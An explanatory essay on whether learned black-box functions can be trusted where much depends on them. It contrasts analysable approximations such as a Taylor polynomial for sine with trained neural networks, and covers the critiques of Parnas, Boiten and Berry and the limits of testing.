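# Black-box approximation of functions and documented, analysable models: is it a mistake to rely on a learned function nobody can analyse?

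## What separates a black-box approximation from a documented, analysable model?

In machine learning, a computer works out an input-output rule from examples, so no person has to write the rule. For instance, a program given enough CT scans with their diagnoses can arrive at a rule that estimates the probability of a tumour on a new scan. Engineers learn how such a rule behaves mainly by testing it. Traditionally, they have also asked for a written account of what a model computes, which inputs it covers and how large its error can get, in enough detail for somebody else to check on paper. Some engineers and scientists hold that a rule without such an account differs in kind from a model that has one, and that nobody should trust the rule where much depends on the answer.

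A function assigns one output to each input. An approximation is a second function, usually easier to compute, whose outputs stay close to those of the first. Trained networks are approximations, and so is most of what engineers calculate with. A small example from school mathematics shows where the two kinds differ.

### A polynomial with a known error

Take sin x, the height of a wave that starts at 0, reaches 1 at x = π/2 and finishes a full cycle at x = 2π, where its value is 0 again. Adding and multiplying alone will not produce it exactly, but this short polynomial comes close when x is small:

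x − x³/6 + x⁵/120

The polynomial consists of the first terms of the Taylor series, an infinite sum that equals sin x, and Taylor's theorem bounds the error from leaving out the rest. The next missing term contains x⁷, and no derivative of sine exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the error at x is at most |x|⁷/5040. Between −π/2 and π/2, the error is at most 0.0047. This bound holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range, and nobody has to run the polynomial to know it.

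At x = 2π the polynomial gives about 46.5, but the correct value is 0. This large error is predictable, because the error formula allows an error of up to about 77 there, and anyone who has read that the polynomial is meant for inputs between −π/2 and π/2 will know not to use it at 2π. Users can also apply the error formula to needs its author never considered. For example, a user who can accept an error of 0.01 can work out that the range extends to about 1.75 in either direction. A user who needs the sine of 2π can subtract 2π from the input, because sine repeats with that period, and evaluate the polynomial at 0, where it is exact.

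A documented model comes with a statement of what it computes, on which inputs and with what error. An analysable model has a description from which a reader can derive its behaviour on untested inputs. The polynomial is both, but a model can have one property without the other. For example, a manufacturer could print the error bound and withhold the polynomial, leaving the buyer with documentation but nothing to analyse.

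### Networks, built and trained

A neural network is another recipe for functions. Its basic part, the unit, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and one further number, and passes the sum through a fixed function with a bend in it. The dominant choice today is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone: ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). A layer is a row of units that all work on the same inputs, and each layer takes the outputs of the one before. With a single input and one "hidden" layer between input and output, the whole network is a sum:

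f(x) = c + a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘx + bₘ)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, shows that two layers without a bend in their activation function multiply out to a single straight-line function, however many weights they have. With ReLUs, each unit adds a hinge, a point where the graph changes slope, so the graph of a network with one input is a chain of straight segments.

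Somebody who knows sine can build such a chain by hand. Zhao works through a simpler version, with units that jump from 0 to 1. Each point of a grid gets a jump whose height is the change in the target since the previous grid point, so the output equals the target at every grid point. If the slope of the target never exceeds ρ, the target changes by at most ε between points spaced ε/ρ apart, which keeps the error within ε everywhere. The slope of sine never exceeds 1, so about 670 jumps match the polynomial's 0.0047 over its range. Far fewer hinges are needed, because straight segments between points on the sine curve miss it by at most the square of the spacing divided by eight, and 17 segments are enough.

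This hand-built network is as well documented and analysable as the polynomial, so whether a model is a black box does not depend on whether it is a polynomial or a network. A reader can even derive the network's error at 2π. Its output continues in a straight line beyond the last hinge and reaches about 1.4, which is wrong but much closer to the true value than the polynomial's 46.5.

In practice, people almost always train networks instead of building them this way. For sine, training would start from random weights and a list of examples, say a thousand values of x in the range and their sines. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the examples, commonly by the average squared difference. The training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would, and repeats this many times. This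 procedure is called gradient descent. The result is a learned function, an input-output mapping whose parameters come from fitting examples rather than from a designer. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article on what researchers mean by an interpretable model, most automated decisions based on machine learning use models fitted to input-output pairs like this.

The maker then tests the network on inputs not used in training. Suppose the largest error at a thousand such points is 0.003. On that evidence, the network is more accurate than the polynomial. But the error was not measured at the infinitely many other points in the range, and none of the examples or tests has any bearing on 2π. The user gets a record of measured errors but no bound on the error.

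Somebody could still work out the bound for a network this small. It has only one input and a few dozen segments, so they could list the hinges and compute the worst error between them. The networks people argue about have thousands of inputs, many layers and billions of weights, which makes listing the hinges impractical.

### What universal approximation guarantees

A common defence of neural networks appeals to the universal approximation theorem. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper sceptical about AI, treats this defence as the first theoretical objection its argument has to answer.

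Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer whose units use a continuous function σ that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. He proved that for every continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube, and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a finite sum

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N σ(y_N·x + θ_N)

with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached a similar result by another route, for any compact set of inputs (in effect, any closed and bounded one). Hornik (1991) widened the choice of σ to any continuous, bounded function that isn't constant. In the form that Zhao states, any continuous σ will do as long as it is not a polynomial, which takes in the ReLU.

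All of these are existence theorems. Cybenko's proof assumes that such sums cannot approximate some continuous functions and derives a contradiction, so it does not construct a network. He wrote that he had "focused only on existence", and he strongly suspected that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues also left open how many units a given accuracy requires. They concluded that failures in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few units, or a target that the inputs don't fully determine.

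According to Zhao, a trained network is useful only if the chosen class contains a good network, training finds it or one nearly as good, and the result does well on inputs outside the sample. The universal approximation theorem establishes only the first condition, and only if the network can be as large as necessary. It does not show that gradient descent with finite data will find the right weights, a limit that *Why machines will still not rule the world* also stresses. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) defines the gap as the difference between the complexity of an approximation that is possible in theory and that of one that can be computed from the available information, typically a finite number of samples. Newer constructive theories, which *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) reviews,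 do pair guarantees with explicit training procedures, but those guarantees cover only networks trained by those procedures.

The theorem also does not provide a way to recognise a good network. Two networks can agree at every test point while only one stays within ε of the target function between those points. Cybenko noted a related limit for classification, where a network sorts inputs into categories. He showed that a network can make the total volume of wrongly sorted inputs as small as desired, but the result does not guarantee where those inputs lie.

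As Zhao notes, polynomials are also universal approximators, by the much older Stone–Weierstrass theorem. So universality is no reason to prefer networks to polynomials, and it can't replace a missing error bound. The sine polynomial has a bound because somebody proved one for that polynomial.

### Average error and worst error

A low average error can make a fit look excellent even when the error at some points is much larger. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much.

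Taking more samples may not be enough to guarantee that a learned function is accurate everywhere. Berner and colleagues considered ReLU networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units and weights between -2 and 2. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 at every input for any function such a network can represent, any training method would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe. This is because a network can contain a narrow spike between the sample points, and the samples alone cannot distinguish a function with the spike from one without it. By contrast, m samples determine a polynomial in one variable if its degree is known to be below m, so six values are enough to determine the sine polynomial for anyone who knows that its degree is five.

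This is a worst-case result. Every training method does badly on at least one target, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical targets are that bad. They also assume that the learner knows nothing about the target beyond the type of network, which is often too pessimistic. If the error that matters is an average over the kind of data the model will be used on, the number of samples needed stays manageable. A low average error may be enough for recommending films, but it may not be for a face-recognition lock, where an attacker can choose the input.

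### Three meanings of "black box"

People call something a "black box" when its workings are secret, when they are too complicated to follow, or when someone has chosen not to look at them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term in the first two senses, for functions that are proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Its main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, which the US justice system uses in parole and bail decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again.

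A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is complex, and the two problems need different remedies. If a company sold the sine polynomial sealed inside a chip, its customers would have a black box only until the company published the formula. Publication helps much less with a large network. When a developer releases the weights, anyone can read every number and still have no idea how the model works. A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, states that these coefficients have clear meanings, while a network's parameters are often hard to interpret.

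That contrast has exceptions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that a linear model with a huge number of variables, or an unwieldy list of rules, can be harder to understand than a compact network. Clear-looking coefficients can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

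Engineers can treat any model as a black box, even when they have its full description. They may do so because studying only inputs and outputs takes little effort and works the same way for every model. Most evaluation in machine learning is done this way, since the usual scores require only predictions and the true answers. Someone who ran the sine polynomial through a thousand tests without reading the formula could end up knowing no more about it than about the trained network. The software engineer David Parnas objects in principle to choosing not to look inside.

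"Black box" can also describe a person's access to a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigators of AI incidents by what they can obtain. An outside regulator with black-box access gets inputs, outputs and other externally visible behaviour, while the model's owner, with white-box access, gets the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced the model. The same model can therefore be a black box to one party and not to another. Even someone with white-box access may not understand what they see.

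### How a model came about, and what it computes

Much of what a white-box investigator receives describes how the model was made. For the network fitted to sine, a complete record would include the thousand examples, the number of units, the random starting weights, the size of each weight adjustment and the number of repetitions. Somebody with that record and the same software and hardware could repeat the training and expect to get the same network. They would still have to run the network at x = 1.2345 to find its error there, and they would not know its largest error over the whole range.

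A record of data sources and training settings is still useful. An investigator can use it to trace a fault to a bad batch of data. A buyer can see that the training examples stopped at π/2, which is a good reason to distrust the network at 2π. But the record can't replace a statement of what the function computes and how large its error can be, and readers can easily mistake a long record for one.

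For the polynomial, the two kinds of documentation nearly coincide, which may be why people used to such models don't always distinguish them. "The Taylor series of sine around 0, cut off after the fifth power" describes how somebody arrived at the polynomial, and a theorem lets us derive the error bound from that description. Similarly, for fitted linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even for data that nobody has collected yet. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* calls this algorithmic transparency and finds it lacking in modern deep learning. It is distinct from being able to step through a model's whole calculation in reasonable time, and both are distinct from being able to attach a meaning to each input and parameter.

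### Grey-box models

Many models mix the two approaches. In a grey-box model, known equations supply the structure and data fill in the rest. (Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" to mean partial access, such as that of a firm that has the logs of a rented model but not its weights.) Rudin describes a similar range among interpretable models. At one end, people understand how all the variables relate. At the other, a model obeys only a light constraint, for example that its output must rise when a certain input rises. The constraints can also be physical ones that come from knowledge of the field.

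Suppose an engineer knows from physics that a signal is a pure wave, A·sin(ωx + φ), and only needs to find A, ω and φ. She fits them to accurate samples of sin x between −π/2 and π/2. Her formula will give a value close to the correct one, 0, even at 2π, far outside the samples, because the wave shape came from the physics. If she is wrong about the physics, she can't trust the formula outside the samples, so the equation needs separate evidence.

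Berner and colleagues note that the barrier in their impossibility result may disappear if someone knows that polynomials approximate the target well, because they can fit a polynomial first and then write it out as a network. But most of the weights would then be fixed in advance, which is very different from how people use deep learning.

Known equations can also limit the error from a part that nobody understands. For example, a network can be trained to predict the small difference between the earlier sine polynomial and the true sine, with its output cut off at ±0.0047. Within the range the polynomial covers, the true difference also lies between those limits, so the corrected answer can't be wrong by more than 0.0094, twice the polynomial's own bound, whatever the network computes. The typical error may well be much smaller than the polynomial's, but the user has only measurements to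 support that.

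## Why do some engineers and scientists call the black-box stance flawed in principle?

David Parnas, a software engineer, has argued since the 1980s that nobody should trust a program with anything important unless its makers know how it will behave, even if it has a good record of right answers. In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2018) warned that programs that almost always work can be the most dangerous. He had explained a year earlier, in the *Communications of the ACM* column *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, that people come to depend on such a program and so may miss a failure. Even if they notice it, they may be unable to carry on without the program.

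Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University in Leicester, spent the first 20 years of his research career on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to check software against a precise specification. In an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, he similarly argues that it is irresponsible to use large neural networks in serious applications. He thinks the reasons are foundational, so better technology of the same kind won't remove them, even if more data or a larger network reduces the number of errors.

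Neither of them sets the case out in steps, but their arguments fit together like this:

1. When much depends on a system, its makers must know how it will behave on every input it may meet.
2. Testing can't give them this knowledge.
3. Only analysis of a documented structure can.
4. Learned functions have no such structure.

If all these claims are true, nobody should use a learned function where much depends on it. The duty to know is a professional norm, while the limit on testing is largely mathematical. It is mostly a question of fact whether analysis is the only alternative to testing and whether learned functions lack the structure that analysis needs.

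### The duty to know

Parnas takes the duty from older branches of engineering. When he was a student, his engineering teachers used physics and mathematics to analyse a product thoroughly, while his AI teachers had a "try it and fix it" attitude to programming. He holds that anyone who builds a device for other people must know when it is trustworthy and tell them when it isn't. For a program, this means documenting its domain of applicability, the set of situations it can handle correctly. A truly trustworthy program also warns users who go outside that domain. The sine polynomial could meet this standard with one extra line of code that rejects any input outside −π/2 to π/2.

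Parnas is strict about programs because computers follow whatever instructions they are given. A person can use a rule of thumb fairly safely, since most people will ignore it when following it would be stupid. AI researchers have called programs built on such rules "heuristic", and Parnas puts machine learning in the same category because it may fail in unusual situations. In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, his reply to a reader who wrote in about the column, he says that programs will be untrustworthy if they come from AI methods instead of "solid mathematical models". But in his 2018 slides, he says engineers should also use data to improve a program's performance, after using physics and mathematics to guarantee that it is correct.

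An old dispute over a doctoral thesis illustrates why Parnas wants a documented domain. The thesis presented an AI program that generated parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a text. Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, told Parnas that the thesis was good because it showed AI solving a practical problem. Robert Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, thought it was bad because nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and he could prove that known mathematical methods handled more. Someone who had only watched the program work would have had no reason to suspect these limits.

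Parnas also claims that analysis produces better products. He describes a comparison of two heating and cooling systems, in which an AI program reacted to the temperature of each room while engineers used a model of how heat flows through the building. The engineers' system kept temperatures steadier and used energy more efficiently. Some of his other evidence is dated, such as his 2017 statement that neural networks could perform simple tasks and that conventional programs were generally more efficient, which is hard to reconcile with today's language models. But a duty to know how a system behaves would apply equally to a network that performs well.

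Experiments can't refute a duty, but people can disagree about where it applies. Parnas thinks AI methods are harmless when a wrong answer is acceptable, as it may be from a phone assistant. He also allows heuristics where a bad guess can't make the result incorrect. Boiten accepts networks within larger systems that can reliably detect the networks' errors, and in fields such as weather prediction, where people never expected certainty.

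### What testing leaves open

A black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels can take about 10³⁰ different forms, so nobody can test an image classifier on all of them. Testers run a sample and assume that the system behaves similarly on the rest. Learned functions can have the narrow spikes that Berner and colleagues described, so testers often have little basis for that assumption. This limit matters less when testers already know a lot about the function, such as the degree of a polynomial, so the premise applies mainly to testing with little other knowledge.

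Even when some failures are acceptable in theory, the required failure rate may be too low for anyone to measure. In *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, the computer scientist John Rushby gives the example of airliners. Official guidance says that no catastrophic failure should occur in the operational life of all aircraft of one type, which is about a billion hours. Testers can manage about 100,000. If a system runs for 100,000 hours without failing, Rushby puts the chance that it will survive another 100,000 at about 50%, and the chance that it will survive a billion at practically zero. He concludes that engineers need some other ground for confidence, which they get by scrutinising the code and its development. Many products, such as film recommenders, need far less reliability, so these figures are no obstacle to using them.

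The choice of tests matters as well as their number. Parnas examined a 1967 thesis about a program that supposedly understood both drawings and typed questions about them. It did well in the author's demonstration, but when Parnas tried it himself, he repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. He reported this to the thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, who answered that "the system was not designed for antagonistic users." Parnas thinks that designers must expect careless and antagonistic users, and that demonstrations mislead because the demonstrator avoids the cases that fail.

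### What a network lacks

Boiten thinks the underlying problem is that networks lack compositionality. A system is compositional if people can understand the whole from the meaning of its parts and how they fit together. For example, a payroll program may have one module that calculates overtime and another that calculates tax. Different people can write and check the modules separately, then combine them and rely on the earlier checks.

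This allows a kind of black-box use that neither Parnas nor Boiten objects to. A programmer who needs a tax figure can use the tax module without reading its code, because somebody has written down what the module should compute and checked that it does. Parnas is best known for "information hiding", the practice of designing modules so that other programmers don't need to know their insides. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) even recommended writing a precise black-box specification for each module before programming begins. He objects to components for which nobody has such a specification.

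Each unit in a neural network follows an exact formula. According to Boiten, however, neither the formulas nor the connections between units are much help in explaining what the network does as a whole. This takes away several of the tools that software engineers normally use:

- Engineers can't test the parts separately, because no part has a job of its own to test it against.
- They can't measure coverage in a meaningful way. With ordinary code, testers can record which lines have run during the tests, and any line that never ran is an obvious gap. In a network, Boiten notes, every computation involves the entire system, so there is no such gap to find.
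- They can't make local repairs. A programmer who finds a wrong tax figure can correct the tax module and leave the overtime module alone. Retraining may change weights throughout a network, so it can introduce new errors that are hard to discover.

Boiten goes too far when he adds that regression testing, in which developers repeat old tests after a change, is impossible, since developers can repeat any test they have kept. But they learn less from a pass than they would after a local repair, because retraining could have changed the response to any input outside the test set. He also objects that many of these systems can answer the same question differently each time, so one correct answer shows only that a correct answer is possible. Testers can deal with this more easily, by asking the same question many times and counting the correct answers.

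His description fits the large networks he is writing about, but not every learned function. The computer scientist Peter Norvig points out, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), that Newton's law of gravitation is a trained model, because physicists estimate the gravitational constant from experiments. Nobody calls it a black box. A network is hard to analyse because it has billions of fitted numbers and nobody designed them to mean anything in particular. Boiten does not claim to have proved that this will always be so. He would love to see compositional neural networks, though he expects them to be hard to build. A trained network may also already have useful parts that nobody has found yet.

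The claim that only analysis of a documented structure will do also has problems. The capped network that corrected the sine polynomial in the last section has an error bound derived from the polynomial and the cap, and this bound holds even if the network is completely unintelligible. A documented structure gives people something to check, but they can still make mistakes when they check it. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, reports that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong", and he doesn't attribute this to wickedness.

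### Chomsky's complaint and Norvig's reply

Scientists have a related dispute about whether a model that predicts well has to explain anything. At a 2011 MIT symposium, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the success of statistical models of language. Chomsky answered that researchers had adopted a notion of success he thought was new in the history of science, which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data."

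Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* quotes a lecture from the year before in which he made the same point. Physicists look for the laws of motion, he said, by designing experiments that leave out most of what happens in nature, not by filming falling leaves and running a massive statistical analysis on the tapes. Likewise, he said, nobody studies how bees communicate by collecting videos of swarms and predicting what the bees will do next.

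In an essay replying to Chomsky, Norvig grants that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by reading them one at a time. But he thinks people can learn from where it succeeds, where it fails and how it improves with more data. He also argues that valuing accurate description is not new. He looked through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that every item was more about modelling the world accurately than about insight. He admits that he may be biased and that the distinction is hard to apply.

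One of Norvig's experiments shows more directly what a fitted model can pick up. In 1957, Chomsky used the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to criticise a family of simple statistical models. The sentence is grammatical, the same words in reverse order are not, and nobody had encountered either one before. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it rated the grammatical version about 10,000 times as probable as the reverse. The model had evidently found some regularity that carries over to new sentences, although a linguist can't identify that regularity from the score alone.

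The *Language Log* post, by a linguist who studied under Chomsky, agrees with him that explanation is the key motive of science but disputes his account of how scientists get there. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees, began studying them because he had seen how they respond to brightly coloured flowers and doubted another scientist's laboratory work, which had apparently established that they were colour-blind. His students and successors recorded bee behaviour in great detail, and the post argues that they would have welcomed much more data. One commenter adds that Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations, long before Newton explained them.

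Another of Norvig's examples shows what people lose when they have only the data. If every US Supreme Court justice present shakes hands with every other, n justices make n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table could instead list the answers for zero to nine justices, ending with 36. Norvig regards the formula and the table as the same theory, since they give the same answers for every possible attendance. But he grants that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth justice, because it gives 45 and the table has no entry for ten.

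The dispute about science overlaps with the engineers' dispute, but resolving one would not resolve the other. The handshake table explains nothing, yet it is completely reliable for up to nine justices because anyone can check all ten entries. A short rule that anyone can read may be less reliable. Norvig tested "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English text and found it right about 75% of the time, compared with 79% for "I before E" without the exception. He sides with the statistician Leo Breiman, who was willing to accept accurate functions of no recognisable form. Even if Norvig and Breiman are right about science, an engineer may still need to know how large a function's errors can be.

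### Ordinary software is opaque too

Hardly any ordinary software meets Parnas's standard either, as he has said himself. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, and submitted eight short essays on why the shield's software would be untrustworthy. He wrote that companies release software when they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management, without knowing that it is correct, and that users learn to work around the errors. He thought even the military software that people depended on every day was probably incorrect. He said this was partly because a program can be in an enormous number of states, and partly because programs, unlike most older engineering products, don't behave like continuous functions.

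He had also found it hard to do better. In 1977 the US Navy asked him to rebuild one of its real-time programs using the methods that academics recommended. The job was supposed to take two to four years but was still unfinished in 1985. His team had shown that it could write complete and precise requirements for military software, but had not yet shown that the methods led to reliable code that was small and fast enough. He concluded that the recommended rules were all easier to state than to follow.

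More than thirty years later, he was still critical of practice. In a 2019 letter to Communications of the ACM, he wrote of neural network researchers who seemed proud that their devices surprised them: "A good engineer would feel shame not pride." He argued that developers of safety-critical products must know exactly what those products will do in all possible circumstances, but admitted that they rarely do because the systems they build are so complex and badly structured.

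Someone who trusts a phone's operating system, which nobody has fully analysed, can't consistently reject a neural network just because nobody has analysed it. Parnas (2025) avoids this inconsistency by being strict with both. In a keynote to the International Conference on Software Engineering, he said that AI software will always be untrustworthy, but also that governments will find it very difficult to regulate AI as such. He proposed a set of properties to require of all critical computer systems, and argued that such rules would protect people from dangerous AI along with other bad software.

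A network in a flight-control system should also be compared with code written to safety standards, not with a phone. Such code gets far more scrutiny than a word processor. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin (2025) replied to a member of a system-safety mailing list who wrote that language models would inevitably replace hand-written code in safety-critical systems. He said this didn't match the industries he knew, most of which have standards for safety-critical code, such as DO-178C for avionics and ISO 26262 for cars.

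Software that nobody has analysed also differs from software that nobody knows how to analyse. When a payroll program miscalculates someone's tax, a programmer can usually follow the calculation to the faulty line. People wrote that line for a purpose, so they can say what it should have done. This advantage shrinks as programs get larger and messier, and readable code doesn't guarantee it. When Parnas criticised AI in 1985, he mainly criticised rule-based programs, in which people had written every rule. He trusted them even less than badly structured conventional programs, because programmers kept adding rules for cases that the old ones didn't cover, and nobody could tell when the result would fail.

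### What full analysis takes

The most thorough way to analyse a program is to prove that it meets its specification. By 1985, Parnas had seen such proofs only for programs that were well under 500 lines long and performed easily defined mathematical tasks. He had never seen one for something like a model of the Earth's gravity field. He also doubted that people could rely on large proofs, because mathematicians publish mistaken ones and a long proof may be read only by its author.

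Later work has made part of this out of date. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code meets a formal specification and had a computer check the proof, so nobody has to rely on a human reader to check every step. seL4 is far larger than the programs Parnas had seen verified, though still very small compared with a phone's complete operating system. Full analysis is therefore possible for some software that people really use, but for seL4 it took years of specialist work.

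Such specialists are scarce. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, a talk on formal verification, Miyazono (2025) suggests that automation and AI could soon make up for the shortage. If this forecast comes true, the cost of proofs will become a weaker excuse for leaving ordinary software unanalysed.

Making proofs easier to produce won't help when nobody can write the specification. Parnas saw this problem in missile defence too. Nobody knew in advance what enemy warheads and decoys would look like, so there was no trustworthy specification to prove the software against. A proof based on a wrong specification would not show that the system did what people needed. Similarly, there is no formula for deciding which arrangements of pixels on a CT scan show a tumour, which is the main reason for learning from examples.

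Parnas's advice for such cases is to change the problem. He describes a research laboratory that tried to build a robot to fetch tools for assembly-line workers. The workers threw used tools into a box, and the best vision software of the time couldn't pick out the right one from the heap. Eventually the workers handed each tool to the robot instead. The robot put it away, recorded its location and could retrieve it easily. This is a good solution when designers control the surroundings, but they can't control how tumours are arranged in a patient's body.

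### A specification with confidence limits

Daniel Berry, a specialist in software requirements at the University of Waterloo, shares much of Parnas's unease but thinks that his hope of prohibiting AI, or of making it behave logically, is unrealistic. Berry (2023), in *Origins of RE for AI*, proposes changing what counts as a specification. He starts from a standard formula in his field:

D, S ⊢ R

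D stands for domain knowledge, the facts about the world in which the system will work. S is the specification of the system's behaviour, and R is the requirement, what people want to be true in the world. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from D and S. In Berry's example of a traffic light, R is that cars on crossing roads don't collide, and S is that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. S alone isn't enough, because a driver may ignore a red light. D therefore has to state that drivers obey the law and that their cars work.

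Even for conventional software, this is not quite a proof. Berry notes that some drivers run red lights, so a realistic D might state that 99.99% of drivers stop. R is an approximation too, because people may have overlooked something, such as a flock of geese near a jet engine. S is the part that logic can deal with. For a traffic light, engineers can hope to prove that the controller always obeys S. Berry says that nobody understands all the code in software as large as Microsoft Word, and people start to describe its behaviour with probabilities.

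He proposes treating S as an empirical claim when the system is an AI. Engineers test the hypothesis that the AI behaves as specified and report the result with a confidence interval, a range that shows how precisely their data estimate the true value. The specification names the measures that engineers will use and the values these must reach, which will usually include the values that people achieve at the same task. It also describes the context of use, including the data that the system learned from.

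Suppose a hospital wants a network to have a recall, the share of tumours it finds, of at least 94%, which is what its radiologists achieve. The engineers test the network on 1,000 new scans that contain tumours, and it finds 960. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to 97.0%, so they have good evidence that the network meets the target. They also need a target for precision, the share of the network's alarms that are correct, because a network could find every tumour by raising an alarm on every scan.

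Writing down targets in advance is better than the practice Berry heard about when he asked doctoral students in AI what made a system correct. One student told him that researchers keep revising a system until such measures are good enough and, when asked how they knew what was good enough, said that they guessed.

But an S of this kind guarantees much less than the sine polynomial's error bound, which covers every input in its range. The hospital's interval describes an average over many scans, and the network could still miss some rare type of tumour every time. This S also depends on a new claim in D, that future scans will resemble the test scans. If the hospital buys a different scanner, that claim may become false even though the network hasn't changed, and the engineers will have to test again.

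Berry therefore requires engineers to know how often a system fails, and on what kind of input, instead of what it will do on every input. How much assurance is lost depends on the failure rate that people can accept. If radiologists miss 6% of tumours, a thousand scans are enough for a useful comparison with them. But for an aircraft component that must not fail catastrophically in a billion hours, 100,000 hours of testing leave a confidence interval thousands of times too wide.

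## How much can be learned about a function from its inputs and outputs alone?

Parnas and Boiten hold that engineers can't determine by testing how a system will behave on every input. Edward Moore proved a mathematical version of this claim in 1956, showing that no finite set of tests can identify a completely unknown machine. Moore's machines are far simpler than neural networks. Each has a finite number of internal states, and a fixed rule determines which state it moves to after each input. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that for any machine and any finite set of tests, some other machine would give the same results in those tests but behave differently in a further one.

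Suppose a sealed box has one button and a lamp, and the lamp stays off through 1,000 presses. The button may be connected to nothing, or the box may contain a counter that turns the lamp on at press 1,001. Another thousand presses would rule out that counter, but not one set for press 2,001.

As Fields puts it, tests can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. The theorem means that people can't treat a model of the machine as complete just because it fits everything they have seen, though they can still build one and test it further.

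A tester who knows a limit on the number of states can find out whether the lamp will ever come on. If the box has at most 1,000 states, for example, 1,000 presses are enough. With only one button, the box's next state depends only on its current state, so within 1,000 presses it must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself.

Such a limit makes a complete test possible, but the test may still be too long to carry out. If a box has two buttons, a reset switch and at most 10 states, trying all 524,288 sequences of 19 presses is enough to work out its behaviour. With up to 20 states, the sequences are 39 presses long, and there are about 550 billion of them.

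### When testers can try everything

In his 1985 essays on missile defence, Parnas wrote that exhaustive testing was normal practice before digital computers, when discrete-state systems had few states. Computer hardware has a huge number of states, but much of it consists of many copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test completely. Software lacks this repetition, so engineers cannot test it the same way.

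Exhaustive testing is practical for some software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a 2014 paper, describes an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in service. Even a simple version of the environment ran 320 cases a second on each core of an ordinary computer, so one core could test ten million inputs in under nine hours. When there are too many inputs to test, testers may still be able to cover every input that matters for one requirement, such as all the conditions in which the software must request a safe shutdown. They then need a separate argument about unnecessary shutdown requests.

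Testing every possible input also works for very small learned functions. The network fitted to sine has no memory, so the order of the tests makes no difference, and a computer that stores x as a 32-bit number can represent only about 4.3 billion values. A tester checking a million values a second could compare the network with sine at all of them in 72 minutes and find its largest error without looking at its weights. But the same test on a network with two such inputs would take nearly 600,000 years.

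### Continuity and steepness

Parnas had a different reason for trusting analog systems, such as traditional electrical circuits. In his view, they "can contain no hidden surprises" because their behaviour is continuous, meaning that a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. Engineers can analyse such a system mathematically and test whether its parts stay within their normal operating range. If a circuit also contains a few parts that switch abruptly, such as diodes, engineers can analyse each of the few combinations of switch positions separately.

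But a network of ReLUs is continuous too, since a ReLU has a bend but no jump. Like a diode in a circuit, each unit is either off or on, and for any given combination of on and off units, the output is a straight-line function of the inputs. A network with 1,000 hidden units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too many to check one by one. A continuous function can also be arbitrarily steep, so it can have the narrow spikes that Berner and colleagues described. To rely on Parnas's argument, engineers need to know how steep the function is and how many inputs it has.

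The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant. For a function f, it is the smallest number K such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · d(x, y)

for every pair of inputs x and y, where d(x, y) is the distance between them. For sine, K is 1. When a function has several inputs, there are different ways to measure distance, and the simplest is to take the largest difference in any one input.

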